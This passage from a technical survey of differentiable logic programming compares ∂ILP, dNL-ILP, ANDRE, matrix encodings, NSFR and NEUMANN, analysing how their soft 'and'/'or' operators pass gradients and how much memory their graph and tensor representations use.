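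Memory was the main limit. ∂ILP stores the intermediate values of every candidate pair for every atom, witness and step. For the path task with three steps, the paper's formulas give about half a million numbers for five constants and 2.8 billion for a hundred, or 11 gigabytes at four bytes each. The largest term grows with the cube of the number of constants. With three-place predicates, which ∂ILP excludes for this reason, it would grow with the fourth power. Evans and Grefenstette, though, regard the need for templates as the key weakness. They tried to avoid it by trying all possible templates in order of size, which took a large cluster of machines.

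### Learning which atoms enter a rule

Payani and Fekri (2019), in *Inductive Logic Programming via Differentiable Deep Neural Logic Networks*, attach weights to atoms instead of whole rules. Their system, dNL-ILP, lists all the atoms that could occur in a rule's body and gives each one a membership weight m between 0 and 1. If the atoms have the soft values x₁, x₂ and so on, the value of the body is

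product over i of 1 − m_i (1 − x_i)

An atom with m = 1 contributes the factor x to the product, and an atom with m = 0 contributes the factor 1, which leaves the product unchanged.

For the path task, dNL-ILP needs 8 weights for the rule with two variables and 18 for the rule with three, against ∂ILP's 464. These 26 weights also cover far more programs, because a body can contain any subset of the 18 atoms instead of at most two. But every atom influences the product until its weight reaches 0. If the two correct atoms are true and have weight 1, while the other sixteen are false and each keep a weight of 0.05, the body's value is 0.95 to the power 16, or 0.44, although the rule is almost right.

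The smaller number of weights allows predicates with three arguments and longer rules. dNL-ILP learned a recursive definition of multiplication from examples with the numbers 0 to 6, with addition as background knowledge. It also learned to sort lists of up to three elements, using a rule whose six body atoms were chosen from 176 possible ones. An exhaustive search would have to cover more than 30 billion sets of six atoms. The user still has to set the maximum number of rules and the maximum number of variables in each rule.

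Payani and Fekri also tested the system on four relational datasets, two of them with about 7,000 constants. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. dNL-ILP scored 0.97 on predicting which molecules cause mutations, 0.95 on matching bibliography entries and 1.00 on a film database, beating the earlier methods in the comparison on all three. Without recursive rules, the film score fell to 0.76. On a dataset about who advises whom in a university department, dNL-ILP scored 0.51, while the best earlier method scored 0.91. Payani and Fekri suspect that the large surplus of negative examples caused the low score.

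Sharifi, Wei and Fallah (2026) continue this approach in *ANDRE*. Their system converts the relational data into rows, each of which holds the soft values of all candidate body atoms and the correct value of the head, so it fits a single application of a rule, whereas ∂ILP trains through all T steps. For each candidate atom, it learns three weights that sum to 1, for including the atom, including its negation or leaving it out. Extra terms in the loss penalise rules that are not well formed, such as those with a head variable that is missing from the body.

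ANDRE found fully accurate rules for all ten classical tasks that Sharifi and colleagues tried, as did DFORL, a differentiable rule learner from 2024. They report that ∂ILP failed completely on even numbers, but Evans and Grefenstette reported that it succeeded on that task in all 200 runs, so the set-ups probably differ. A test on artificial data with uncertain body atoms and partly wrong labels is more informative. For a target program of three rules with 5% to 25% of the labels flipped, ANDRE's average accuracy was 0.75 and DFORL's was 0.48. Much of the advantage comes from ANDRE's soft "and" and "or". When Sharifi and colleagues replaced them with product-based operators, average accuracy on data with correct labels fell from 0.92 to 0.76. They expect ANDRE to have difficulty with deeply nested rules, and the conversion into rows may lose some of the relational structure.

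### Programs as matrices

If the rules are known, a matrix can represent the whole ground program. Earlier matrix methods by Chiaki Sakama and colleagues computed fixed points by repeated multiplication but were not differentiable. *Differentiable Logic Programming for Distant Supervision* (Takemura and Inoue, 2024) presents an encoding that can be used to train a neural network.

The encoding uses two matrices of zeros and ones. The program matrix Q has one row for each ground rule and two columns for each atom, one for the atom and one for its negation. Each row has a 1 in the columns that match the rule's body. The head matrix D has one row for each atom and one column for each rule, with a 1 where the atom is the rule's head. For the five-edge graph and the two path rules, Q is 150 × 100 and D is 50 × 150.

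Let w be the valuation followed by the values of the negated atoms, which are 1 minus the originals. Multiplying Q by 1 − w counts the false atoms in each rule body. The body is true if the count is 0, and D then adds up the true bodies for each head:

h = min(1, D (1 − min(1, Q (1 − w))))

For values of 0 and 1, this formula is exactly T_P. Takemura and Inoue warn that the semantics holds only for these values and that intermediate values have no natural meaning. Still, the formula gives a body with two atoms at x and y the value max(0, x + y − 1), which is the lower Fréchet bound for a conjunction, and gives a head the sum of its bodies capped at 1, which is the upper bound for a disjunction. Two atoms at 0.7 and 0.6 give a body value of 0.3, whereas multiplying them gives 0.42. Because the formula combines a lower bound with an upper one, its overall result is neither a lower nor an upper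 bound on the probability.

This does no harm in the simplest task, learning to read digits when the only labels are sums of two digits. Each of the task's 100 rules has one body atom, which represents what both images show, for example a 3 and a 5. The formula leaves the value of a single body atom unchanged. If that value is the product of the two digit probabilities, the formula adds the probabilities of mutually exclusive cases, which gives the exact probability of the sum.

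Takemura and Inoue compared their method with three systems that call a symbolic solver during training: DeepProbLog, DeepStochLog and NeurASP. In the operator task, the network learns to recognise handwritten plus, minus and multiplication signs from the results of calculations. In the membership tasks, the label is only whether a certain digit occurs among three or five images. The table gives training time and accuracy on individual images, with each system limited to 30 minutes. The matrix results are for rules alone, without added constraints.

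| Task | DeepProbLog | DeepStochLog | NeurASP | Matrix method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 97.8%, 471 s | 95.8%, 21 s | 97.7%, 85 s | 97.7%, 31 s |
| Operators | 87.8%, 323 s | 87.8%, 128 s | 80.9%, 26 s | 99.5%, 154 s |
| Membership, three images | 92.3%, 1,782 s (three of five runs timed out) | 92.9%, 398 s | 91.7%, 192 s | 87.8%, 10 s |
| Membership, five images | timed out | timed out | timed out | 86.3%, 12 s |

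Takemura and Inoue state that their method learns faster on every task except the operators, but DeepStochLog was faster on the sum of two digits. The gain is clearest on membership among five images, which no other system finished. With three images, their method was faster but about four to five points less accurate. The matrices can also become large, since adding two-digit numbers already takes a 10,000 × 20,000 program matrix.

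### From fixed rules to rules learned from images

*Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning* (Shindo, Dhami and Kersting, 2021) adapts ∂ILP's tensor operations to images with several objects. Its system, NSFR, first uses a vision network to estimate each object's position and the probabilities of its possible colours and shapes. Small differentiable functions then turn these estimates into soft values for ground atoms. For example, the value of "object 3 is red" is the probability of red that the network gave object 3, and the value of "objects 1 and 2 are close" comes from a trainable function of the distance between them.

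NSFR's index tensor has four dimensions, for rules, head atoms, witnesses and positions in the body, so rules can have more than two body atoms. As in ∂ILP, the system gathers the values and multiplies them along the body, but it combines the witnesses by log-sum-exp, where ∂ILP takes the maximum. NSFR makes M separate soft choices from the candidate rules, one for each rule in the program, instead of weighting pairs of rules, and joins the results with another soft "or". It can process a batch of images at once.

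Shindo and colleagues tested NSFR on Kandinsky patterns, which are pictures of simple shapes that follow an abstract rule, such as containing two pairs of objects with the same shape. NSFR's test accuracy was 100% on four patterns and above 95% on the other two. A standard image classifier reached 100% on the training pictures for all six patterns but only 51% to 57% on the test pictures. They also tested NSFR on CLEVR-Hans, a set of rendered 3D scenes whose training data contains misleading regularities. For example, a large cube that matters for one class is always grey in training but can be any colour in the test. On the version with three classes, NSFR scored 98.4% and an image classifier scored 70.3%.

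In all these tests, NSFR received the correct rules in advance, while the image classifiers had to learn the pattern. The results therefore show that soft forward chaining can reliably execute known rules on a vision network's output, but not that it can discover rules.

αILP, published in 2023 by largely the same group, was designed to learn the rules. It generates candidate rules by beam search, which repeatedly extends the most promising rules found so far, and then trains their weights. The user still limits the search by declaring which predicates may appear and with what kinds of arguments. In tests on Kandinsky patterns and CLEVR-Hans, αILP and the later NEUMANN reached similar accuracy, and Shindo and colleagues report that NEUMANN outperformed purely neural baselines.

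NEUMANN's advantage over αILP was that it used less memory. A tensor needs the same number of slots for every atom and every rule, even when some are unused. For the two path rules and five points, NSFR's index tensor would have 1,040 entries, counting rows for a constantly true and a constantly false atom. Only 275 of these entries would refer to a body atom of some ground rule, and the rest would be padding. NEUMANN stores the connections between atoms and ground rules as a graph, which let it handle visual reasoning tasks that were too large for the tensor-based systems.

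## Soft "and", soft "or" and the gradients they pass

Differentiable forward chainers use different soft "and" and "or" operators. The choice of operators determines both the value of a derived fact and how training divides an error in that value among the facts used to derive it. An operator that gives sensible values may still divide errors badly.

### Soft "and"

Evans and Grefenstette took their candidates for "and" from the t-norms of fuzzy logic. The order and grouping of a t-norm's inputs make no difference, raising an input never lowers the result, and combining x with 1 gives x. Every t-norm therefore agrees with two-valued "and" on 0 and 1, but the values in between are open. Three t-norms are standard:

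- the product t-norm, xy
- the Gödel t-norm, min(x, y)
- the Łukasiewicz t-norm, max(0, x + y − 1)

If x and y are the probabilities of two facts, the probability that both hold is exactly the product when the facts are independent. The minimum is the upper Fréchet bound on the probability that both hold, and the Łukasiewicz t-norm is the lower bound.

Suppose a rule derives path(a,e) from edge(a,b), with value x, and path(b,e), with value y. If "and" is the product xy, its derivative is y with respect to x and x with respect to y, so each input receives a gradient unless the other is 0. The minimum has derivative 1 for the smaller input and 0 for the larger. The Łukasiewicz t-norm has derivative 1 for both inputs when they sum to more than 1, and 0 for both when they sum to less.

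| t-norm | Value at x = 0.7, y = 0.6 | Derivatives for x and y | Value at x = 0.4, y = 0.3 | Derivatives for x and y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.42 | 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.3 and 0.4 |
| Gödel | 0.6 | 0 and 1 | 0.3 | 0 and 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.3 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

If path(a,e) is true, the Łukasiewicz t-norm's output of 0 for the values 0.4 and 0.3 is as wrong as possible, but it passes no gradient to correct the error. Longer rule bodies make this worse. If the values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the gradient is zero for half of all pairs and five-sixths of all triples. With ten body atoms, only about one combination in 3.6 million passes any gradient.

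Evans and Grefenstette chose the product because gradients "flow evenly" to both inputs, although the smaller input actually receives the larger derivative. This is usually desirable because the smaller input is the one keeping the conclusion's value low. The product's weakness is that each derivative is the product of all the other values, which can be very small. With ten body atoms at 0.5, each atom's derivative is 0.5 to the power 9, or about 0.002. The loss function can compensate for this. ∂ILP uses cross-entropy, so the loss for a positive example is the negative logarithm of its predicted value. If that value is simply xy, the loss is −log x − log y, and its derivative with respect to x is −1/x, however small y is.

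### Soft "or"

A forward chainer needs a soft "or" to combine the witnesses for a rule's body, to combine rules with the same head, and to merge new conclusions with the previous valuation. Each t-norm has a matching "or", found by negating the t-norm's inputs and its result. The minimum gives the maximum, the product gives the probabilistic sum, and the Łukasiewicz t-norm gives the bounded sum, min(1, x + y).

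The maximum passes the whole gradient to its largest input. The probabilistic sum, x + y − xy, has derivative 1 − y with respect to x and 1 − x with respect to y, so both inputs receive a gradient until one of them approaches 1.

Log-sum-exp is γ log(exp(x/γ) + exp(y/γ)), where log is the natural logarithm and the smoothing parameter γ is a small positive number. *Gradients of Softmax and Logsumexp* shows that its gradient is a softmax, here of the inputs divided by γ, so the derivatives are positive and sum to 1. In the five-edge program, suppose the route from b to e through c has the value 0.5 and the route through d has 0.4.

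| Soft "or" | Value of path(b,e) | Derivatives for the routes through c and d |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
| Probabilistic sum | 0.7 | 0.6 and 0.5 |
| Bounded sum | 0.9 | 1 and 1 |
| Log-sum-exp, γ = 0.01 | just above 0.5 | 0.99995 and 0.00005 |

With γ = 0.01, log-sum-exp is smooth but behaves almost like the maximum during training. The weaker route gets a noticeable share of the gradient only if its value is within a few hundredths of the stronger one's. A larger γ would spread the gradient more widely but distort the values more.

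### Four versions of ∂ILP compared

Evans and Grefenstette tested the effect of these choices on their 20 tasks. They compared the standard version, two versions with different t-norms, and one that merged new conclusions with old ones by taking the maximum instead of the probabilistic sum. They ran each version from 200 random starts per task and counted a run as successful if its mean squared error on new data was below 0.0001.

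| Task | Standard | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Maximum merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers, defined through odd ones | 100% | 44% | 52% | 34% |
| Length of a list | 92.5% | 59% | 6% | 82% |
| Grandparent | 96.5% | 61% | 0% | 96.5% |
| Points on a cycle | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Buzz (divisibility by five) | 14% | 35% | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| Average of all 20 tasks | 84% | 74% | 46% | 77% |

On eight easy tasks, all four versions succeeded every time. On the other twelve, the Łukasiewicz version did by far the worst, and on five it never succeeded. The cycle task suggests why. ∂ILP's rule for a cyclic point needs only one body atom, a path from the point to itself, but ∂ILP rules have two, so the atom is repeated. If that atom has the value v, the body has the value max(0, 2v − 1), which is 0 until v exceeds 0.5. Early in training, v is probably lower than that, because the weight is still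 spread over many candidate rules. A body that pairs a derived atom with a given fact avoids the problem, because the fact has the value 1 and v + 1 − 1 is v.

Buzz is the only task on which another version beat the standard one, succeeding in 35% of runs. Evans and Grefenstette do not explain the exception, and they give the standard version's success rate as 30% in the text but 14% in the results table. With 200 runs each, the difference between 35% and 14% is far larger than chance would produce, but chance could explain the difference between 35% and 30%.

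Maximum merging lowered the average success rate by 12 percentage points on the ten tasks listed as recursive, but by only 1 point on the other ten. Evans and Grefenstette say only that it hindered the flow of gradients. Without negation, the values a rule derives never decrease from one step to the next, so the maximum always selects the new value and passes no gradient back through the old one. The probabilistic sum passes gradients back through both.

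The input facts in these tasks were all certain, and the intermediate values came only from undecided rule weights. The comparison therefore shows which operators help gradient descent find rules, but not which ones handle uncertain facts best.

### The bias of log-sum-exp

Log-sum-exp always exceeds the maximum of its n inputs, by at most γ log n, which occurs when all the inputs are equal. With γ = 0.01, a hundred false inputs give 0.01 × log 100 = 0.046 instead of 0, and two true inputs give 1.007 instead of 1. A value above 1 can break training, because cross-entropy for a negative example takes the logarithm of 1 minus the predicted value, which is then negative and has no real logarithm. Implementations must therefore clip or rescale the result.

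Several papers print the formula without such a correction, including the NEUMANN paper by Shindo and colleagues and *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (2023), which describes NUDGE, a system that chooses an agent's actions by forward reasoning. *Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming for Structured Examples* (2021) also uses log-sum-exp to merge each step's conclusions with the previous valuation, so a false atom gains about 0.007 from the first merge alone.

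In NSFR, Shindo and colleagues keep the results in range by dividing all of them by the largest whenever it exceeds 1. As a side effect, when a fact with two certain derivations is scaled from 1.007 to 1, a fact with a single certain derivation falls from 1 to 0.993. The two facts can belong to different images, because the largest value is taken over the whole batch.

Rescaling also leaves the excess at the lower end almost unchanged. In a tensor-based system, the hundred false inputs may be padding, so even an atom that no rule can derive gets 0.046. Averaging the exponentials instead of summing them would bring this back to 0, but a single certain derivation among a hundred slots would then get only 0.954. These errors hardly matter when a system only checks whether a value is above 0.5, but they matter more if later rules reuse the values or someone reads them as probabilities.

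### Fuzzy operators in a loss function

van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, study a larger collection of operators in a related setting. There, a rule does not derive new facts. A network assigns a value to every atom, fuzzy operators compute how true the rule is of those values, and training adjusts the network to make the rule truer. This allows the network to learn from unlabelled images.

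In their running example, the rule is that any part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. The network gives 0.9 to "object 1 is a chair", 0.95 to "object 2 is part of object 1", 0.5 to "object 2 is a cushion" and 0.1 to "object 2 is an armrest". A sensible correction would raise the value for the cushion. The three families of operators, each with its own version of "if-then", produce different corrections. The last four columns give the derivative of the rule's truth value with respect to each atom.

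| Operators | Truth of the rule | Cushion | Armrest | Chair | Part of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.62 | +0.77 | +0.43 | −0.43 | −0.41 |
| Gödel | 0.5 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.75 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The Gödel operators make exactly the sensible correction here. The Łukasiewicz operators push just as hard towards denying that object 1 is a chair, and the product operators do so less strongly.

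van Krieken and colleagues conclude that many fuzzy operators, including some of the best known, are highly unsuitable for gradient-based learning. An extreme case among their six t-norms is the drastic product, which is 0 unless one input is exactly 1, so its gradient is zero for all values in between. The Yager t-norms, which they also consider, include the Łukasiewicz t-norm and approach the minimum as a parameter p grows. With p = 2, the inputs 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.5, with derivatives 0.6 and 0.8, but low enough inputs still give 0 and no gradient.

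Van Krieken and colleagues also find a strong imbalance between the gradients for the "if" and "then" parts of a rule. If a is the value of the "if" part and c is the value of the "then" part, the product version of "if-then" has derivative −(1 − c) with respect to a and derivative a with respect to c. Two unrelated objects might have a = 0.01 and c = 0.1, which gives −0.9 for the "if" part and 0.01 for the "then" part. Most pairs of objects in a picture are unrelated, so most of the training signal would go toward lowering the values of conditions that the network already considers false. They designed a new family of implications, called sigmoidal implications, to counter this. The problem does not carry over directly to forward chaining, which computes the head's value from the body and has no soft "if-then" to satisfy.

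Another of their results does apply to ∂ILP, which pairs the product with the maximum, although the product's matching "or" is the probabilistic sum. In their experiments with partly labelled data, the largest improvement over ordinary supervised training came from non-standard combinations of operators like this, which do not obey the usual laws of logic. The minimum and maximum are the only t-norm and matching "or" that distribute over each other, which matters when derivations share facts.

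### Attention instead of multiplication

ANDRE, the rule learner by Sharifi and colleagues, replaces multiplication with a weighted average. Its soft "and" weights each input x by exp(−βx), divided by the sum of these terms over all inputs, so the smallest input counts most. ANDRE sets the sharpness β to 20, so the inputs 0.7 and 0.6 get weights of 0.12 and 0.88, and the result is 0.612. The soft "or" uses exp(βx) instead, so the largest input counts most. A sigmoid centred on 0.5 pushes the result towards 0 or 1 after each rule's "and", and again after the final "or".

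Unlike log-sum-exp, these averages always stay within the range of their inputs. A hundred false inputs give exactly 0, and two true ones give exactly 1. The soft "or" can still fall below the maximum, since one input at 0.3 among 99 zeros gives 0.24.

Sharifi and colleagues argue that products of uncertain values decay towards 0, as do their gradients, and that attention reduces this problem. This follows from the formulas when the inputs are similar. With ten atoms at 0.5, each atom's derivative is 0.1 under attention and about 0.002 under multiplication, before the sigmoid. When the inputs differ, attention passes nearly all the gradient to the smallest, as the Gödel t-norm does.

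The larger input can even receive a gradient with the wrong sign. If an input has value x and weight w, and the "and" returns C, the derivative with respect to that input is w(1 − β(x − C)), which is negative for any input more than 0.05 above the result. For inputs of 0.7 and 0.6, the derivatives are −0.09 and 1.09. Raising the 0.7 to 0.8 lowers the result from 0.612 to 0.604, so ANDRE's "and" violates the t-norm condition that raising an input never lowers the result. The sigmoid can also weaken the gradient, since its derivative is 2.5 at a body value of 0.5 but only 0.18 at 0.1.

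The main evidence that attention passes better gradients is the drop in average accuracy when Sharifi and colleagues replaced it with product-based operators. The test did not measure gradients directly, and the data favour attention for another reason. In the labelling procedure they describe, a rule body is true if every atom in it, after any negation, has a value above 0.5. This means the minimum must be above 0.5, so an operator close to the minimum fits the labels almost by construction. Multiplication fits them less well, since two atoms at 0.7 give 0.49. For bodies with two atoms whose values are uniformly distributed, the product is below 0.5 in about 39% of the cases labelled true. Better gradients may have contributed to the gain, but the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the labels.

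Sharifi and colleagues also prove that for any set of inputs, some finite β brings their "and" closer to the minimum than the product is. Their matching proof for "or" wrongly assumes that the probabilistic sum is below the maximum. For two inputs of 0.5, the probabilistic sum is 0.75 and the maximum is 0.5. The conclusion still holds if the proof compares absolute errors instead. However, being closer to the minimum is an advantage only if the minimum is the correct value, and the correct value for independent facts is the product.

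### Exactness against trainability

Logical exactness often conflicts with trainability. When ∂ILP merges a conclusion with the same conclusion from an earlier step, the maximum is correct because a repeated derivation adds no evidence, whereas the probabilistic sum counts it again. If a rule derives a fact with a small value b in each of T steps, the probabilistic sum gives roughly Tb, and its derivative with respect to b is about T times as large as the maximum's. The probabilistic sum therefore overstates the value but provides a stronger training signal, and it succeeded more often. The overstatement does little harm if training ends with rule weights close to 0 or 1 and the input facts are certain, but it remains if the input facts are uncertain.

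A more recent system goes further in the same direction. AbdAlmageed (2026), in *SoftReason*, describes a learned version of T_P that answers questions about people in photographs. It multiplies two body values for each of m = 20 possible witnesses and combines the products x₁ to x_m as

1 − ((1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) … (1 − x_m))^(1/m)

Without the exponent 1/m, this would be the probabilistic sum, which gives 0.9 for one witness at 0.9 and nineteen at 0. With the exponent, the same witnesses give only 0.11, although AbdAlmageed describes the resulting values as approximate probabilities.

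The exponent helps at the start of training. If an untrained network gives every fact the value 0.5, each witness has the value 0.25. The probabilistic sum of twenty such witnesses is 0.997, and its derivative with respect to each is only 0.004. The averaged version gives 0.25, with a derivative of 0.05 for each. Its low values matter less because SoftReason compares candidate answers with each other, and a reduction that affects all candidates equally does not change their order. SoftReason answered 94.3% of the test questions correctly, against 62.4% for the best earlier system compared. However, it chose each answer from 20 candidates, and the experiments do not test the averaging separately.

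One way around the conflict is to compute the answer and the gradient with different operators. *Mind the Gap* (2025) explores this for logic gate networks, in which each unit learns which logic gate to be. These networks train with soft mixtures of gates and lose accuracy when a single gate finally replaces each mixture. The paper adds random noise to the choice of gates. It also tries using exact gates in the forward pass, which produces the output, and soft gates only in the backward pass, which produces the gradient. It reports up to 4.5 times faster training and a 98% reduction in the gap between the soft and exact networks. A forward chainer could similarly apply the exact T_P and take its gradient from a soft version. But that gradient would belong to a different function from the one that produced the answer, so following it might not reduce the actual error.

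## Message passing on a graph of facts and rules

NEUMANN avoids the padding in index tensors by representing the ground program as a graph. It computes its soft "and" and soft "or" by passing messages along the graph's links.

Message passing works on any graph. Each node holds a number or a vector. In every round, it collects messages from its neighbours, combines them with a function that ignores their order, such as a sum or a maximum, and updates its value with the result. After T rounds, information has travelled at most T links. Most graph neural networks learn the functions that form and combine messages, but NEUMANN takes these functions from logic and learns only the rule weights.

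### The reasoning graph

The reasoning graph of Shindo and colleagues has one node for each ground atom and one for each ground rule. Each rule node has incoming links from the atoms in its body and an outgoing link to its head atom. A single extra node, which is always true, serves as the body of every rule that has none.

For the path program with five constants, the 50 ground atoms and 150 ground rules make 200 nodes, not counting the extra one. Each of the 25 ground instances of the first rule has one body atom, so it has two links. Each of the 125 instances of the second rule has three links, which brings the total to 50 + 375 = 425 links. The node for path(b,e) receives links from six ground rules, one for a direct edge and five for the possible intermediate points.

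The graph depends only on the program and its constants, so NEUMANN builds it once and reuses it for every image. This lets a graphics processor handle a batch of images in parallel.

### One round of messages

Let a_i be the value of atom i, r_k the value of ground rule k, and w_k the rule's weight. Each round has two halves:

- from atoms to rules: r_k ← softor(r_k, product of a_j over the body atoms j of rule k)
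- from rules to atoms: a_i ← softor(a_i, softor of w_k × r_k over all rules k with head i)

Here softor is log-sum-exp. The first half performs the test inside T_P, and the second collects the heads of the ground rules that fire. Including the old a_i corresponds to the variant of T_P that also returns its input. The old r_k has no counterpart in T_P, which keeps no record of which rules fired earlier. Including it would make no difference if softor were an exact maximum, because body values never fall from one round to the next.

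Suppose a network gives edge(a,b) the value 0.7, edge(b,c) 0.9, edge(b,d) 0.8, edge(c,e) 0.5 and edge(d,e) 0.6. All other atoms start at 0, and both rules have weight 1. In the first round, the five edge values pass unchanged to the matching path atoms. In the second round, the rule that reaches e from b through c gets 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the one through d gets 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so path(b,e) becomes about 0.48. In the third round, path(a,e) becomes 0.7 × 0.48, or about 0.34. If the edge values were probabilities of independent facts, the probability of path(b,e) would be 0.45 + 0.48 − 0.216 = 0.714, and that of path(a,e) would be 0.50.

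If the maximum were exact, the inputs were certain and the rule weights were 1, the messages would reproduce T_P exactly. NEUMANN can still miss part of the least fixed point because it runs for a fixed number of rounds. With only two rounds, it would not derive path(a,e). In programs with function symbols, the limit on nesting also removes facts. The experiments with lists use a limit of three, so the graph contains no lists of four elements and no facts about them. Log-sum-exp, by contrast, makes values slightly too high. More rounds and deeper nesting recover missing facts but take more time and memory.

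### Linear against quadratic memory

Shindo and colleagues state that the graph's memory grows with the number of ground atoms plus the number of ground rules, whereas a tensor's grows with their product. They are right about the graph if rule length is limited, because a ground rule with n body atoms adds one node and n + 1 links. Their claim about the tensor assumes one entry for each pair of a ground atom and a ground rule, which would be 50 × 150 = 7,500 entries for the path program.

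But the index tensor of NSFR and αILP has only 1,040 entries for this program, because its entries do not correspond to pairs of atoms and ground rules. The difference becomes very large with more constants.

| Constants | Nodes in the graph | Links in the graph | Entries in an NSFR-style tensor | Ground atoms × ground rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 425 | 1,040 | 7,500 |
| 100 | 1,030,000 | 3,020,000 | 8,000,800 | 20.2 billion |

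For this program, the number of links and the number of actual entries in the tensor both grow with the cube of the number of constants. Each link takes two numbers to store, one for each end, so at a hundred constants the links need about three-quarters as much space as the tensor.

The graph saves more memory when a program has many predicates. A tensor has a row for every atom under every rule, so doubling both the predicates and the rules quadruples the size of the tensor but only doubles the size of the graph. A single long rule also enlarges the whole tensor, because every rule gets enough slots for the longest body and the largest number of witnesses. Both representations require grounding, and a program with a billion ground rules is too large for either.

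A sparse tensor, which stores only the entries in use, would also leave out the padding. Shindo and colleagues reject this option because sparse tensors do not support slicing and gathering, which differentiable forward chaining uses repeatedly. This is a limitation of tensor software, and ordinary index lists avoid it. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes NEUPRO, a system that stores its reasoning graph as index lists.

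Such a list for the two routes from b to e would contain the values of edge(b,c), path(c,e), edge(b,d) and path(d,e). A second list, 1, 1, 2, 2, gives the ground rule each value belongs to. Scatter-product multiplies the values that belong to the same ground rule, which gives 0.45 and 0.48. A third list assigns both results to path(b,e), and a scatter version of softor combines them. These lists are both a sparse tensor and a description of a graph. The memory saving therefore comes from leaving out the padding, and message passing is one convenient way to organise the computation.

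The saving can be large. *BlendRL*, which combines a neural and a logical policy for playing video games, reuses NEUMANN's graph and equations. According to *BlendRL* (2024), a tensor-based reasoner could train on at most 100 parallel copies of the game Seaquest on one graphics processor, while the graph-based one could handle more than 500.

### Agreement with αILP

Shindo and colleagues tested whether the messages carry out forward chaining by comparing NEUMANN with αILP on two small programs, recording the value of every atom after each of five steps. The first program starts from the fact that 0 is even and has one rule, with weight 1, that adding 2 to an even number gives another even number. Both systems gave values close to 1 to the atoms stating that the even numbers from 0 to 10 are even, and neither derived that any odd number is even.

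The second program looks for points on a cycle in a graph with six points. One cycle runs through a, b and c, another through e and f, and d lies on neither. A rule with weight 0.54 joins two consecutive edges into a new edge, and a rule with weight 0.51 marks a point as cyclic if it has an edge to itself. NEUMANN and αILP again produced nearly the same values at every step.

This agreement shows that the graph and the tensor compute the same values, but not that those values are correct probabilities. NEUMANN multiplies by a rule's weight each time it applies the rule. A derivation that e is cyclic joins edges once, which gives 0.54 × 0.51 = 0.28, ignoring the error from log-sum-exp. A derivation that a is cyclic joins edges twice, which gives 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.51 = 0.15. If each weight were the probability that its rule holds, as in Scallop, both points would be cyclic with probability 0.28,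 because both are cyclic whenever the two rules hold. Shindo and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm has no connection to established probabilistic semantics such as the distribution semantics.

### Tests on images

NEUMANN and αILP both classified every test picture correctly for the four Kandinsky patterns whose rules they had to learn. A neural network using the same object detector scored between 73% and 99%. The results of the memory comparison varied widely between patterns.

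| Pattern | Graph size | Tensor size | Graph as share of tensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects close together | 1,173 | 1,548 | 75.8% |
| Two pairs of matching shapes | 6,957 | 56,064 | 12.4% |
| Red triangle near a different object | 4,079 | 130,410 | 3.1% |
| Five objects on a line, with a matching pair | 15,637 | 498,960 | 3.1% |
| Seven objects on a line | 55,632 | out of memory | – |

The rule for two close objects is short and leaves little padding to remove. The rule for seven objects on a line has seven object variables, and there are 5,040 ways to assign them even if each must stand for a different object. αILP ran out of memory on a 40-gigabyte graphics processor, while NEUMANN classified all test pictures correctly. Both systems received the rule for this pattern in advance.

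On CLEVR-Hans, NEUMANN scored 97.4% and αILP 97.5%, so the graph did not improve accuracy. The best neural baseline, which had extra training on its explanations, reached 91.3%. Unlike NSFR in the earlier tests, NEUMANN had to learn the rules. It still relied on a pretrained vision network and on declarations of which predicates a rule may contain.

Shindo and colleagues also designed a harder test, Behind-the-Scenes, with questions about how a pictured scene would look after a change. A typical question is what colour the second object from the left would be after a grey object is deleted. The program turns the picture into a list of colours, applies a list operation, and reads the answer from the result. NEUMANN answered 40,000 such questions about 10,000 pictures, with an accuracy of 0.983 for deleting an object, 0.990 for adding one, 0.984 for reversing the list and 0.987 for sorting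 it. αILP ran out of memory even when it processed one example at a time.

The program for these questions has 149,162 ground atoms and 1,103,954 ground rules, although each picture contains at most three objects in four possible colours. There are only 41 lists of up to three different colours, but a predicate that relates three lists has 41³ = 68,921 ground atoms. The graph made this many rules manageable. The researchers supplied the rules, so the test measures the execution of a known program on a vision network's output. In a separate test, NEUMANN learned programs for list membership, deletion and sorting from pictures, which classified all test examples correctly. For sorting, it first learned what makes a list sorted and could use an existing predicate for permutations.

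NEUMANN was also faster than two other neurosymbolic systems on Kandinsky patterns and CLEVR-Hans. On the pattern with five objects on a line, DeepProbLog did not finish a fifth of the training pictures within 1,000 seconds. However, DeepProbLog computes exact probabilities, unlike NEUMANN. The other system, FFNSL, learns rules with a symbolic solver. It reached high accuracy with 1% of the training pictures but exceeded its limit of 5,000 seconds with more than 10%. NEUMANN could use far more pictures, but its accuracy varied widely when it had only a few.

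### Scoring candidate rules by gradient

NEUMANN also uses the graph to search for rules. αILP scores each candidate rule separately by how well it classifies the examples. NEUMANN puts all candidates into one graph with equal weights, runs the examples through it, and computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. A rule's score is the negative of this derivative, so a rule scores well if a larger weight would reduce the loss. The weights do not change during scoring.

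Suppose the correct rule is that a picture is positive if it contains a red cube, and three candidate rules, each with weight 0.5, test for a red, a blue or a yellow object. In a positive picture, the network gives 0.95 to a red object and 0 to the other colours. The output is about 0.475, and the derivative of its negative logarithm with respect to the red rule's weight is −0.95/0.475 = −2. The red rule gains 2 points, and the others gain almost nothing. In a negative picture whose only object is blue, with value 0.95, the blue rule loses about 1.8 points.

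NEUMANN then adds random noise to the scores and picks the rules with the highest noisy scores, so weaker candidates are sometimes chosen. It refines the chosen rules, for instance by adding a body atom or replacing a variable with a constant, and scores the new versions. After several rounds, it builds a graph from all the rules it has picked and trains their weights.

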